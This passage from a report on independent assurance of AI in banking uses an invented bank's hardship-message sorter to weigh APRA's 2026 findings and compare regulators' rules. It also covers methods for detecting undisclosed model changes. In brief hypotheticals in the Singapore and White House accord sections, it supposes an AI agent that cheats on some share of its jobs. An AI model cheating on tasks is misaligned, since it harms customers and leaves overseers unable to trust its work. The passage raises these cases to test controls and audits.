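| A new channel, language or customer group | Keep the statement for the old use; assess the new use separately |
| A failed assumption, such as a jump in translated messages | Suspend; test a fresh sample of live messages |
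| A warning from the weekly sample | Investigate; suspend if the rate may exceed the tolerance |
| A credible outside report, such as a debt charity's list of lost messages | Investigate and tell the firm that signed |
| A stricter tolerance or a new definition of hardship | Write a new claim and check whether the old evidence supports it |
| A change to the grader or to the staff who label messages | Stop relying on the monitor until someone has retested it |

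Existing evidence is sometimes enough for a new claim, but 2,995 clean messages would not support a stricter limit of 1 in 2,000 at 95% confidence.

Lee and colleagues suggest justifying an update with a controlled release procedure, a comparison between the new and old versions, and live measurements with alert thresholds. The bank can make the comparison with little staff time if the vendor keeps version 4.2 available. It runs both versions on a month's 200,000 messages, and staff read only those that one version sends to the specialists and the other doesn't. If the versions disagree on 1% of messages, staff have 2,000 to read, which takes 17 hours. The comparison finds misses that the new version has introduced, but not those that both versions share.

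Each new version should be compared with the one the firm assessed as well as with its immediate predecessor. If ten successive updates each raised a sorter's miss rate by 10%, each might look harmless, but together they would raise the rate from 0.4 misses in 1,000 to just over 1.

### When the supplier does not disclose changes

These triggers work only if the bank knows that something has changed. Chauvin and colleagues tested whether outsiders can detect changes to models that companies offer over the internet. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 services from 10 providers and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to possible next tokens. The probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and set a high threshold for an alarm.

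They found 37 suspected changes, none in OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The average was 0.86 suspected changes per service per year, which would give the bank's model about a one in three chance of at least one during the six months of the statement.

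The method costs about 14 cents a year per service at the prices of one OpenAI model. But it can't distinguish a new model from a change in hardware or software, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through a large gateway returned the probabilities it needs. The bank's sorter returns only the name of a queue. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses this harder case, in which the user sees only the model's answers.

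The bank could try a simple version by running the same 500 borderline messages through the sorter every night, which takes 50 seconds. If about 5 messages normally switch queues from one night to the next, and one night 60 switch, something has probably changed. The bank still wouldn't know what had changed or whether the sorter had got worse, so it would have to rerun its full test.

A contract could require the vendor to give notice of every change and keep the old version available for a month. APRA found little evidence of specific terms on model updates in the contracts it examined, and a small bank may not have the bargaining power to get them. ETSI would let the bank's software query the vendor's own assessment results, but that also requires a vendor willing to share them. If the vendor refuses, the bank has no good evidence for its assumption that the model changes only when the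 version number does. It could then issue statements that last one month instead of six, or run a model on its own computers, where the vendor can't replace it unnoticed.

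## What APRA found and what it expects

APRA supervises Australia's banks and insurers and most of its superannuation (pension) industry, which together hold about $9.8 trillion in assets, according to APRA (2026). Its prudential standards are legally binding but mostly set out principles, so a bank must manage every material risk, whatever technology creates it, and decide for itself how.

In late 2025 APRA examined how a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees (the companies that run pension funds) used and governed AI. It reported the results on 30 April 2026 in a letter to every firm it regulates. All the firms in the group were adopting AI, and many were trying or introducing it in claims triage, loan processing and conversations with customers. APRA concluded that assurance was not keeping pace with the scale, speed and complexity of AI adoption.

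The letter names no firms and gives no counts, only words such as "few", "some" and "many". In June, *Fight fire with fire* (Suljanovic, 2026) reported on a speech by APRA member Therese McCarthy Hockey and put the size of the group at 11. In a group that small, "few" could mean one firm or three. A supervisor has good reasons not to name firms, but a count such as "3 of 11" would not identify any of them. Without such counts, outsiders will find it hard to tell next year whether firms have improved.

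The findings still deserve some weight, because a supervisor can ask for internal documents that no survey would obtain. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the industry, because APRA chose large firms and offered the lessons to others that may be at an earlier stage with AI. A small bank probably has fewer specialists than these firms, but it may also have fewer AI systems to check.

### Findings on assurance

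APRA found that firms had conventional assurance and change management in place, but that these were often fragmented. One AI system can create security, privacy, conduct and supplier risks at the same time, and a different team may check each of them. Suppose the invented bank's privacy team blanks out every dollar amount before messages reach the sorter. The change protects customers' data, and the security team finds no new weakness. But the sorter relied on the two figures to recognise "my rent is now $600 and I take home $650" as hardship, so its miss rate goes up. Each team has done its own job properly, but the data team's test doesn't show the increase because it used messages that still contained the amounts.

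Firms also relied on point-in-time and sample-based methods, which APRA considers ill suited to "probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". A small sample can easily miss a model's errors. Suppose the bank's internal auditors check 25 hardship messages, which might be enough for a manual control. A sorter that misses 1 in 50, twenty times the bank's limit, would still get all 25 right about 60% of the time.

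Sampling itself is not the problem, though. The bank's own weekly monitoring relies on a random sample, and version 4.2 of the sorter doesn't learn from the messages it handles. A bank that took APRA's sentence literally might replace a sound weekly sample with a dashboard that covers every message but measures the wrong thing. Brown's argument that somebody must still check the monitor at set times applies to that dashboard too.

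Few of the firms had continuous validation or monitoring that would promptly reveal model drift, bias or a failed control. Many risk and internal audit teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly where it acted as an agent, made decisions automatically or helped to write code. As a result, assurance often came after deployment. If the sorter went live in January with a miss rate of 5 in 1,000, and internal audit first examined it in April, about 30 hardship messages would already have been missed, compared with the bank's tolerance of 12 for the half-year.

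AI-assisted programming adds to the backlog. APRA observed that its volume and speed were straining the controls firms use to approve software changes. At the bank, a coding assistant might rewrite the "can't pay" rule as part of a larger code cleanup. A reviewer with 40 changes to approve that day could easily miss the change, and then nobody would know the sorter needed a new test.

### Boards, suppliers and unlisted tools

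Many boards were keen on AI but were still developing the technical knowledge they needed to challenge management. APRA noted that boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries and did not sufficiently examine risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. This limits assurance from the start, because the board approves the tolerance and will rely on the conclusion. Directors who have seen only the vendor's slide showing 99.5% accuracy may never ask how many of the hardship messages the sorter found.

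Suppliers limit assurance further. Firms often bought AI as part of other software and couldn't see which model it used, what data the model was trained on or which other companies were involved. Suppose the sorter's vendor rents its language model from a larger developer. The bank may have a contractual right to audit the vendor, but the vendor can't hand over records the developer never gave it, and may not know when the developer changes the model. APRA found little evidence of contract terms on audit rights. It now expects contracts and governance arrangements to provide enough transparency and auditability for a firm to understand how a model behaves and when it materially changes.

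Some staff were using AI tools outside the approved controls. In many cases firms relied on written policies or after-the-fact checks where a technical restriction could have prevented the use. For example, one of the bank's hardship specialists might paste long messages into a general chatbot and work from its summaries. If a summary left out that the customer's power was about to be cut off, the customer would still wait, even though the sorter had worked correctly. None of the bank's claims or tests cover that chatbot. APRA expects firms to keep an inventory of their AI tools and uses. The letter puts this under governance, but it is also a precondition for assurance.

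### The four expectations

APRA sets out four minimum expectations under the heading of assurance. At the bank they might look like this:

| What APRA expects | What the bank would need |
|---|---|
| Globally recognised control frameworks, including control libraries, and change control for AI | A list of the sorter's controls based on a published framework, and a rule that nobody changes the model, its instructions or the "can't pay" rule without a new test |
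| Integrated assurance across cyber security, data governance, model performance, operational resilience, privacy and conduct | One file on the sorter, and one person who checks whether a change made for privacy or security raises the miss rate |
| Second-line risk staff and internal auditors with the technical ability and tools to assess AI systems independently | Someone outside the data team who can calculate that the limit takes 2,995 clean messages, with access to version 4.2, its logs and freshly labelled messages |
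| Comprehensive risk and security assessments before deployment and throughout the system's life, with continuous monitoring in proportion to how critical the use is | The test before launch and the weekly sample after it, with closer checks on hardship messages than on questions about lost cards |

The bank could meet the expectation on frameworks without learning anything about its miss rate. APRA doesn't name a framework, so ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably qualify. Change control is more useful because it gives the bank a list of when it has to test again.

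Skills will probably be the hardest requirement to meet. APRA wants a bank's own risk and internal audit functions to have the skills and tools, so hiring an outside firm for every assessment might not be enough. A bank with three internal auditors could have to retrain one of them or recruit a statistician who would also read customer messages.

The monitoring expectation leaves the most to judgement. According to the letter, firms should consider a model's purpose, its limitations, how well its outputs can be explained and how it could affect customers. The bank spends more than $170,000 a year on its weekly sample, which is defensible when a miss can lead to someone losing their home. For questions about lost cards, a check of a few hundred messages a month might be enough, because customers will soon ask again by phone. The letter contains no figures to help the bank or its supervisor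 decide where a system belongs between those two levels of checking.

### What the letter leaves open

APRA doesn't define assurance in the letter, and its list mixes controls that reduce a risk with assessments that measure it. A bank could spend its whole assurance budget on controls and report good progress to APRA without knowing whether it misses 1 hardship message in 1,000 or 1 in 50.

The letter also does not require an outside assessor. By "independently" assessing AI systems, APRA means assessment by the second line and internal audit, who work for the bank. Nobody has to sign a statement about a particular system, and neither the annual CPS 220 declaration nor the Financial Accountability Regime requires one.

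Despite these omissions, APRA warns that it will take stronger supervisory action, and where appropriate pursue enforcement, against firms that fail to manage AI risks adequately for their size and complexity. Any such action would presumably rest on the existing standards, but the bank can't tell in advance what would count as adequate.

There is a reasonable case for not requiring outside assessors yet. If APRA had demanded a report on every AI system by the end of the year, firms would have competed for the few people who understand both statistics and assurance. Europe's audits of online platforms also show the problems that can arise when auditors have to supply their own criteria. The case for leaving assurance undefined is much weaker. APRA could have asked in one sentence for evidence and a reasoned conclusion that each material AI risk is within tolerance, and still let banks decide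 how to produce them.

*AI risk report warns financial services against tick-box governance* (Martin, 2026) describes a report by the Actuaries Institute and the University of Technology Sydney that found AI governance lagging in financial services and offered a practical risk framework. The finding agrees with APRA's. The warning about tick-box governance also applies to some of what APRA asks for, because a bank can tick off a policy, an inventory, a reporting line and a training course within a quarter, while measuring the miss rate on hardship messages takes longer and may produce an unwelcome result.

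### The CPS 234 assessments

APRA has required outside assessors before, for cyber security. Its information security standard, CPS 234, took effect in July 2019, and APRA later ordered firms to have their compliance with it independently assessed. In these assessments, which APRA called "tripartite", each firm appointed an auditor who reported to both the firm and APRA.

In July 2023 APRA published the common weaknesses from the first round, which covered about a quarter of the firms it regulates. It expected the programme to reach more than 300 banks, insurers and superannuation trustees by the end of that year. The auditors had found six recurring problems:

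- Firms had not fully identified and classified their critical and sensitive information.
- They did little to assess the security of suppliers who held that information.
- Their programmes for testing controls were poorly defined or poorly carried out.
- They didn't regularly review or test their plans for responding to incidents.
- Internal audit did little to review security controls.
- Firms were inconsistent in reporting material incidents and weaknesses to APRA on time.

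Three of these resemble what APRA found for AI less than three years later: firms knew too little about their suppliers, tested too narrowly and had internal auditors who couldn't keep up. This suggests that firms don't automatically apply what they learn from one technology to the next, so APRA can't assume that the earlier programme has prepared them for AI. It doesn't show that the assessments failed, because a firm could have fixed its security testing in 2024 and then bought a language model that its auditors didn't know how to examine.

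The assessments provided an outside view of hundreds of firms, which the AI letter lacks. Similar assessments for AI would be feasible, but the auditors would need better criteria than the letter provides. CPS 234 requires a firm to notify APRA of a material security incident within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and an auditor can check that by comparing two dates. But two competent auditors could easily disagree on whether the bank's monitoring of the sorter is "proportionate". APRA could avoid this problem by having each firm write down its own claim and tolerance for its most important AI systems. The auditor would then check the reasons for the tolerance and the evidence that the system stays within it.

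APRA is willing to use outside reviewers in other areas. Its Corporate Plan for 2026-27 requires selected large superannuation trustees to appoint an independent party for a "deep dive" into how they govern the valuation of unlisted assets, which aren't traded on an exchange, such as some infrastructure. The plan includes no such requirement for AI. The argument for an independent review is much the same in both cases, because a firm produces its own figure for the value of an unlisted toll road, as it does for the sorter's miss rate, and outsiders can't readily check either.

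### From May to December 2026

In its System Risk Outlook of 21 May, APRA (2026) listed "inadequate assurance over dynamic AI systems" among its key concerns. It promised closer supervision but was still finalising its plan for supervising AI risks. Over the following months, most of its public work on AI concerned cyber attacks. In the June speech, APRA passed on a warning that frontier models, the most capable AI systems, would transform cyber attack and defence within months. McCarthy Hockey also pointed out that a regulatory decision overseas could cut an Australian firm off from a foreign model it depended on.

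If the sorter's model became unavailable for a week, reading all the messages by hand would take more than 380 hours. Three people working 38 hours each could read 3 in 10 of them, leaving about 320 of the week's 460 hardship messages unread. The tolerance is 24 misses a year. APRA expects a credible fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation, and three people are too few to provide one for this inbox.

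In June and July, APRA and the conduct regulator, ASIC, held nine roundtables with more than 380 firms and other organisations. The resulting paper, *Insights from the APRA-ASIC Industry Roundtables* (2026), includes a table of questions for boards and examples of evidence that a firm is prepared, such as crisis exercises, tested backups, maps of which suppliers support which operations, and proof that the firm fixes vulnerabilities within an acceptable time. If a board would first debate a key decision during an incident, the regulators advise treating that as a priority gap.

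The table is more specific than the letter about what a supervisor might want to see, and part of it applies to the sorter. The bank could show a dated record of the board's decision on when to return to sorting by hand, and the results of a rehearsal. But the table is about surviving attacks and outages, and includes no evidence on how often an AI system that is working normally gets a customer's message wrong.

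APRA comes closest in its Corporate Plan to asking for assurance in the sense of evidence that someone else can rely on. It tells firms to expect more frequent and deeper engagement on cyber and AI risks, and expects them to be "readily able to demonstrate how risks are being managed". A bank with a signed assurance statement could answer the same day if a supervisor asked how it knew that hardship messages were reaching the specialists. But a bank with only a policy, a committee and a log of rerouted messages could also claim to have shown *how* it manages the risk. It would still need the test and the argument to show that the risk is within tolerance.

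APRA doesn't appear to be preparing a new standard on AI. The Corporate Plan lists policy changes for all industries on governance, the Financial Accountability Regime and a package to simplify existing rules. The new governance requirements would reinforce what APRA expects of boards. APRA aims to settle them by the end of 2026, and they are due to take effect at the start of 2028. It also plans to keep adapting its supervision of AI as international practice develops.

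In November, APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said that two of the regulator's three concerns about AI had escalated, as Wood (2026) reported in *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*. Owens (2026), in *Seven weeks to a quantum deadline*, highlighted the encryption section of the System Risk Outlook, which was published at about the same time. Australia's signals intelligence agency has recommended that organisations have a plan by the end of 2026 for moving to encryption that quantum computers can't break, and start carrying it out by the end of 2028. The April letter sets no comparable dates for AI assurance.

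APRA's next stress test may provide harder evidence about banks' dependence on AI suppliers. Recamara (2026), in *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks*, reported that the 2027 exercise will model AI-driven disruption for the first time, and that 80 of the top 100 service providers are offshore. An earlier test, completed with New Zealand's central bank in October, combined a deep recession with a cyber attack on a bank-owned offshore operation. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *APRA and RBNZ complete joint bank stress test to promote trans-Tasman resilience* (2026), the results indicated that both banking systems would remain resilient. A stress test can show whether a bank would survive losing its AI supplier, but it is poorly suited to finding a sorter that stays online and loses 1 hardship message in 50 unnoticed, because those errors would not show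 up in the bank's capital.

The letter, the May outlook and the Corporate Plan all raise the possibility of enforcement, but none reports a case over AI assurance. APRA's record on cyber security suggests what one might look like. In June 2023 it required the health insurer Medibank to hold an extra $250 million in capital, after attackers stole customers' data in 2022. Millions of people knew about that breach. Missed hardship messages are less likely to come to light, since each customer sees only one unanswered message.

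ASIC may examine the sorter before APRA does. It plans to review how banks use AI and how this affects customers, with a particular focus on emerging uses, according to iTnews' *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts*. A reviewer who starts from the customers could ask the bank for every hardship case in which the first message waited more than two days, then trace each message back to the queue where it sat.

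## What other supervisors and governments ask for

Suppose the invented bank opens subsidiaries in London, Singapore, Toronto and New York and uses its sorter in all four. Each country's supervisors have their own text on models or AI. If the bank also lends in Paris, it will have to deal with the European Union's AI Act. The table compares these texts with APRA's April letter on five questions.

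| Text | Must the firm state a tolerance? | Must someone independent validate the system? | Must monitoring continue after release? | Must an outsider give a conclusion? | Must a named person sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Australia:** APRA's letter, April 2026 | Existing tolerances apply | Yes, the bank's own risk staff and internal auditors | Yes | No | Not for a single system |
| **Britain:** SS1/23, in effect since May 2024 | The board sets an appetite for model risk | Yes | Yes | No | No, but a senior manager is accountable |
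| **Singapore:** AI guidelines, in phases from October 2027 | The board and senior management set a risk appetite | Evaluation and testing, in proportion to risk | Yes | No | No, but accountabilities must be clear |
| **Canada:** Guideline E-23, from May 2027 | Appetite for model risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **United States:** SR 26-2, April 2026; excludes generative AI | No | Recommended | Recommended | No | No |
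| **EU:** AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Thresholds for tests | Usually not | Yes | Only for some systems | Yes, for the provider |

The financial texts are mainly about whether a model performs as intended. A validator could confirm that the sorter performs as intended even if nobody had decided how many hardship messages it may miss. None of these texts requires an outsider to conclude that a particular harm to customers stays within a stated limit.

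### Britain

*SS1/23* comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, and took effect on 17 May 2024. Its five principles cover model classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the risk from weak models. The PRA applies them to every type of model, including those that use AI, so they would cover the sorter, although they don't single out generative AI or agents.

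However, the principles don't apply to many British banks. The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023) limits them to firms with approval to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Two banks could therefore use the same sorter on the same kinds of messages, and only one would have to get it independently validated. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), an April notice of minor amendments, clarified that following the principles is not a condition of this approval. Firms that receive approval for the first time have 12 months to comply.

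Firms assess themselves against the principles at least once a year and update their boards on how they are fixing any shortcomings, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. A named senior manager is responsible for the bank's whole approach to model risk, including making sure the fixes happen, but doesn't sign anything about the sorter.

The PRA held two meetings with 21 firms in October 2025 about applying the principles to AI. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), report that firms often monitored important models more frequently, but that their policies generally set no numerical tolerances. The PRA thought firms monitored AI models too rarely, and suggested that a check every six months may not be enough for a model that recalibrates itself.

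The sorter doesn't recalibrate itself, but its vendor can replace the model, which has much the same effect. If the miss rate rose to 3 in 1,000 at a random date, a six-monthly check would detect the rise after three months on average. By then the sorter would have missed about 18 hardship messages, more than the 12 the bank tolerates in six months.

The PRA suggested measurable triggers for revalidating a model, fallback models that the firm approves in advance and, in extreme cases, a kill switch. It also suggested that firms set their risk appetite before deploying an AI model and link the triggers to that appetite. A bank that did all this for the sorter would have most of what a stated tolerance needs. But the PRA presented these ideas as its current thinking, not as new requirements.

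Another point in the slides is that models that seem minor separately can create a larger risk together. Suppose one language model reads the bank's app messages, phone transcripts and scanned post, with a separate limit for each. A single bad update could put all three channels over their limits on the same day, even though each had passed its own validation.

The other concerns tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. They assume that inputs are independent, or at least uncorrelated, which is rarely true of real data. The PRA's researchers found that correlated inputs can distort the rankings and make unimportant inputs appear important. At the bank, customers who mention a rent increase may often mention lost overtime too, and a tool could attribute the sorter's output to the wrong one. An assessor who counts misses on labelled messages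 avoids this problem, because the count doesn't depend on why the sorter put a message in a particular queue.

Britain is unlikely to adopt detailed AI rules for banks soon. Breeden and Woods, two deputy governors of the Bank of England, told the finance minister in April 2026 that most participants in the Bank's AI roundtables did not yet see a need for them. Firms that would have to follow such rules have an interest in saying so. But a bank that already has to validate its models can set a limit for missed messages without a new rule.

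According to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*, the Bank of England has made AI a supervisory priority for 2026 and expects a report from its AI Consortium that covers generative AI and agents. Britain's conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples come from its supervision and from schemes such as AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI with the FCA's support.

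### Singapore and Canada

Singapore's guidelines have the clearest scope. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued them on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes generative AI and agents.

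Firms should meet the guidelines' expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capabilities by 7 October 2028. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) describes the November 2025 draft, in which the life-cycle controls include testing, monitoring and change management. A bank could therefore have a board-approved risk appetite for a year before being expected to show that the sorter stays within it. Setting a limit before testing against it makes sense, but a vendor that updates its model every month would release a dozen new versions in that year.

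MAS expects firms to apply the guidelines in proportion to their risks and to manage the risks of third-party AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Firms remain accountable for AI in their services even when another company develops or operates it, CNA reported in *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). If the vendor changed the sorter's model without telling the bank, the bank would still be accountable for the missed messages, so it has a reason to insist on notice of changes.

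Firms also have practical help from a handbook with case studies, which MAS published in March 2026 and a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other organisations helped to develop. More guidance on agents is likely. CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reported in July that agents could face more safety checks before they carry out a task, and MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance would be useful. A check before each change of date by the bank's repayment agent would be a control, but the bank would still need to test whether the agent cheats in more than 1 job in 1,000 with that control in place.

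Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers federally regulated banks and insurers. OSFI's definition of a model includes AI and machine learning methods and is broad enough to cover a language model. The guideline calls for independent review and for monitoring after deployment. How intensive both are depends on the risk rating the institution gives each model.

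The rating could matter more than the rest of the guideline. A bank might rate the sorter as low risk because it makes no lending decisions, and then hardly check it. The PRA found a similar weakness in Britain, where a firm's policy might class every AI model as at least medium complexity while its inventory listed some as low. The sorter would probably rate much higher if the bank considered the harm to a customer whose message is sent to the wrong place.

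### The United States

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that was the main American text until 17 April 2026. They and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation then replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

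The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software, so both parts of the sorter, the language model and the "can't pay" rule, would probably be out of scope. The guidance would have covered an older kind of classifier, trained on past messages to estimate the probability of hardship, even though the language model's errors may be harder to predict.

Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, which may not include the harm to a customer who waits nine days for a reply.

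The guidance refers to a bank's "established performance thresholds" but doesn't call for a separate threshold for each model. Validation normally comes before a model's first use, though a bank with an urgent need can use a model before it is validated if the bank limits that use or watches the model more closely. Internal audit generally checks whether the validation process is rigorous instead of repeating the validation.

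The guidance's idea of "effective challenge" would improve assurance anywhere. It means critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. Independence usually gets more attention than influence. Suppose a junior analyst at the bank notices that the test set contains no messages from the translation app, but can't delay the launch. Even if the analyst is independent, the bank will still launch a sorter with an untested weakness.

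Leaving generative AI out is defensible. Rules that regulators wrote for language models in 2026 could be obsolete by 2028, and in the footnote the agencies tell banks to use their existing risk management to decide how to govern tools outside the guidance's scope. An opinion article in American Banker complains that this leaves bankers to work out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. The complaint is fair, but most of the old principles transfer easily. For example, outcomes analysis, the guidance's term for comparing a model's outputs with what actually happened, works for a language model just as it does for a credit score. The agencies could have recommended it for generative AI without predicting how the technology will develop.

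They may still do so, since the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future".

### Conduct regulators and other supervisors

Conduct regulators are more likely than prudential supervisors to ask about the customer whose message was missed. In October 2024 the Australian conduct regulator, ASIC, published *Beware the gap*, a review of 624 uses of AI at 23 licensed firms. Nearly half of the firms had no policies that considered bias or fairness to consumers. ASIC's planned review of banks could show whether that has changed. But a fairness policy would not show how many hardship messages a bank misses from people who write through a translation app.

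New Zealand regulators are paying more attention to banks' use of AI, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny*. South Africa's Prudential Authority has carried out its first survey of AI in the financial sector. Malinga (2026), in *Banks face stricter AI scrutiny as regulator sharpens focus*, reported that firms named regulatory uncertainty, shortages of AI skills and governance problems among the biggest barriers to adoption. This is some evidence against leaving expectations vague to encourage innovation, since a firm may hesitate to launch a system if it can't tell what its supervisor will accept.

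### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act comes closer to a stated tolerance than any of the financial texts, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. In banking, these include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy. The sorter is probably not one of them, because it only chooses a queue.

Suppose the bank buys a model that scores loan applicants. The Act places most duties on the provider, which here is the vendor. The vendor must test the model against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the model's purpose, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. It then carries out a **conformity assessment**, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and a named person signs a declaration that it does. After release, the vendor must keep monitoring the system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the vendor planned and documented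 the change in the first assessment.

Under the EU AI Act, the vendor of a credit-scoring model does the assessment itself, so its staff can choose the threshold, run the test, judge the result and sign the declaration. In such cases, the Act requires nearly all the parts of an assurance statement except an independent conclusion. Penalties for a false declaration give the vendor a reason to be careful, but even a careful team can overlook a flaw in its own test set. An outside body has to take part for some biometric systems and for many products that already need outside certification under other EU laws, such as medical devices.

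These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A bank that wants evidence about a credit-scoring model before December 2027 will have to ask for it in the contract.

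### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

The UK government published a roadmap for third-party assurance in September 2025 to increase the supply of assessors. It came with £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund and a plan to convene a consortium to lay the foundations of a profession, including a code of ethics and a skills framework. According to Brown, the government was funding pilots by May 2026. He also cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which wants the profession to be "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies".

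A larger profession would make it easier for the hypothetical bank to find a competent assessor. But the roadmap doesn't require banks to hire assessors or vendors to give them access. Demand would have to come from customers, insurers or supervisors, and the British financial supervisors haven't created that demand. Unless banks state their limits, assessors would also have to invent their own criteria, as the Digital Services Act auditors did.

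### Independent verification organisations

Some American states are considering a different model, in which private bodies assess AI systems under a framework that the state sets. Supporters call these bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). In April 2026 Virginia enacted a law that orders its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether such a framework is feasible and to report by 1 November. The commission must consider whether metrics for risk exist, what standards there are for reducing risk, how assessors check that measures to reduce risk work, and what other states do.

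The law requires only a study, so it doesn't oblige any company in Virginia to hire a verifier. Brown argues that the commission's questions match the structure of ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard, almost one-for-one, and that legislators should start from that standard. He is right about competence, criteria, evidence and reporting, but ISAE 3000 is less useful for deciding what a company should gain by passing.

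Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, certification by a private body approved by the state's attorney general would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would give developers a reason to hire assessors without requiring them to. It would also change who bears the loss from a mistake. If a similar law covered financial losses and the sorter were certified, a customer who lost a home after a missed message might have to overcome that defence in court, even if the certifier had never tested the sorter on messages from a translation app.

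Competition between verifiers could make this worse. If a vendor can choose among five approved verifiers, it has a reason to choose the least demanding, and each verifier has a reason not to be known as the strictest. A state could reduce the problem by setting the limit itself, assigning verifiers at random, or withdrawing approval from those whose certified systems fail too often. Withdrawing approval on that basis requires someone to count failures after release.

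### The White House accord

Six major AI companies have promised the US federal government that they will hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.) On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

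The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Under ISAE 3000, an assessor checks that the criteria are suitable before accepting the work. A company could hire an audit firm in December and agree on the scope in February, but by then the firm would already have taken the job and be in a weaker position to object that the criteria are too vague.

Standards for internal controls would also naturally lead to audits of how a company manages its work. An auditor might confirm that a developer has a safety team, that the team reviews every release and that someone records its decisions. All three could be true of a developer whose model cheats on 1 job in 50. The audit would become assurance only if the developer also stated a limit for such failures and the auditor reached a conclusion about whether the model stays within it.

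The auditors could still help the bank test an assumption it can't verify alone, that the model changes only when the version number does. If the bank's vendor rents a model from one of the six companies, that company's auditor could confirm that customers receive notice of every change to a model. This would give the bank independent evidence for its assumption, but the vendor would have to pass the notices on.

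## Evidence on whether independent assurance works

Any study of outside assessors should test whether they reported the truth and whether people suffered less harm as a result. Either can happen without the other. The bank's outside firm might correctly report that the sorter misses 5 hardship messages in 1,000, and the board might launch it anyway. Or the firm might wrongly approve the sorter, but only after its questions had led the bank to put more people on the manual queue. Studies of AI assurance can rarely show whether the assessors were right or whether they reduced harm, so the better evidence comes from factories, websites and company accounts.

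### Early tests on AI systems

Kim and colleagues, who see assurance as a way to improve a system as well as judge it, tried their framework on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had abandoned before the assessment. They interviewed four employees and learned that the firm had started the project largely because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was feasible. The tool's designer described "building something that no one was asking for", and the project team hadn't adequately consulted the intended users.

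The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. The researchers interviewed seven people there. One end user wanted concrete information on the tool's later effects and had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and some knowledge was lost when people left.

A bank would want to know about problems like these before a launch. But the researchers collected no data on how well either model performed, and nobody else assessed the same systems to check their findings. They also didn't track what the agency did next, and no assessment could reduce the harm from a tool that its owner had already abandoned. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory, and they think a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study that follows systems over time.

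The researchers also interviewed six experts, whom they found through professional contacts and referrals. Most thought the framework was sound and usable, but they judged it from a ten-minute presentation. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. PwC, which sells assurance, sponsored the university centre that helped to fund the work. This is still more evidence than usual, because an earlier review found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

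### New York City's bias audits

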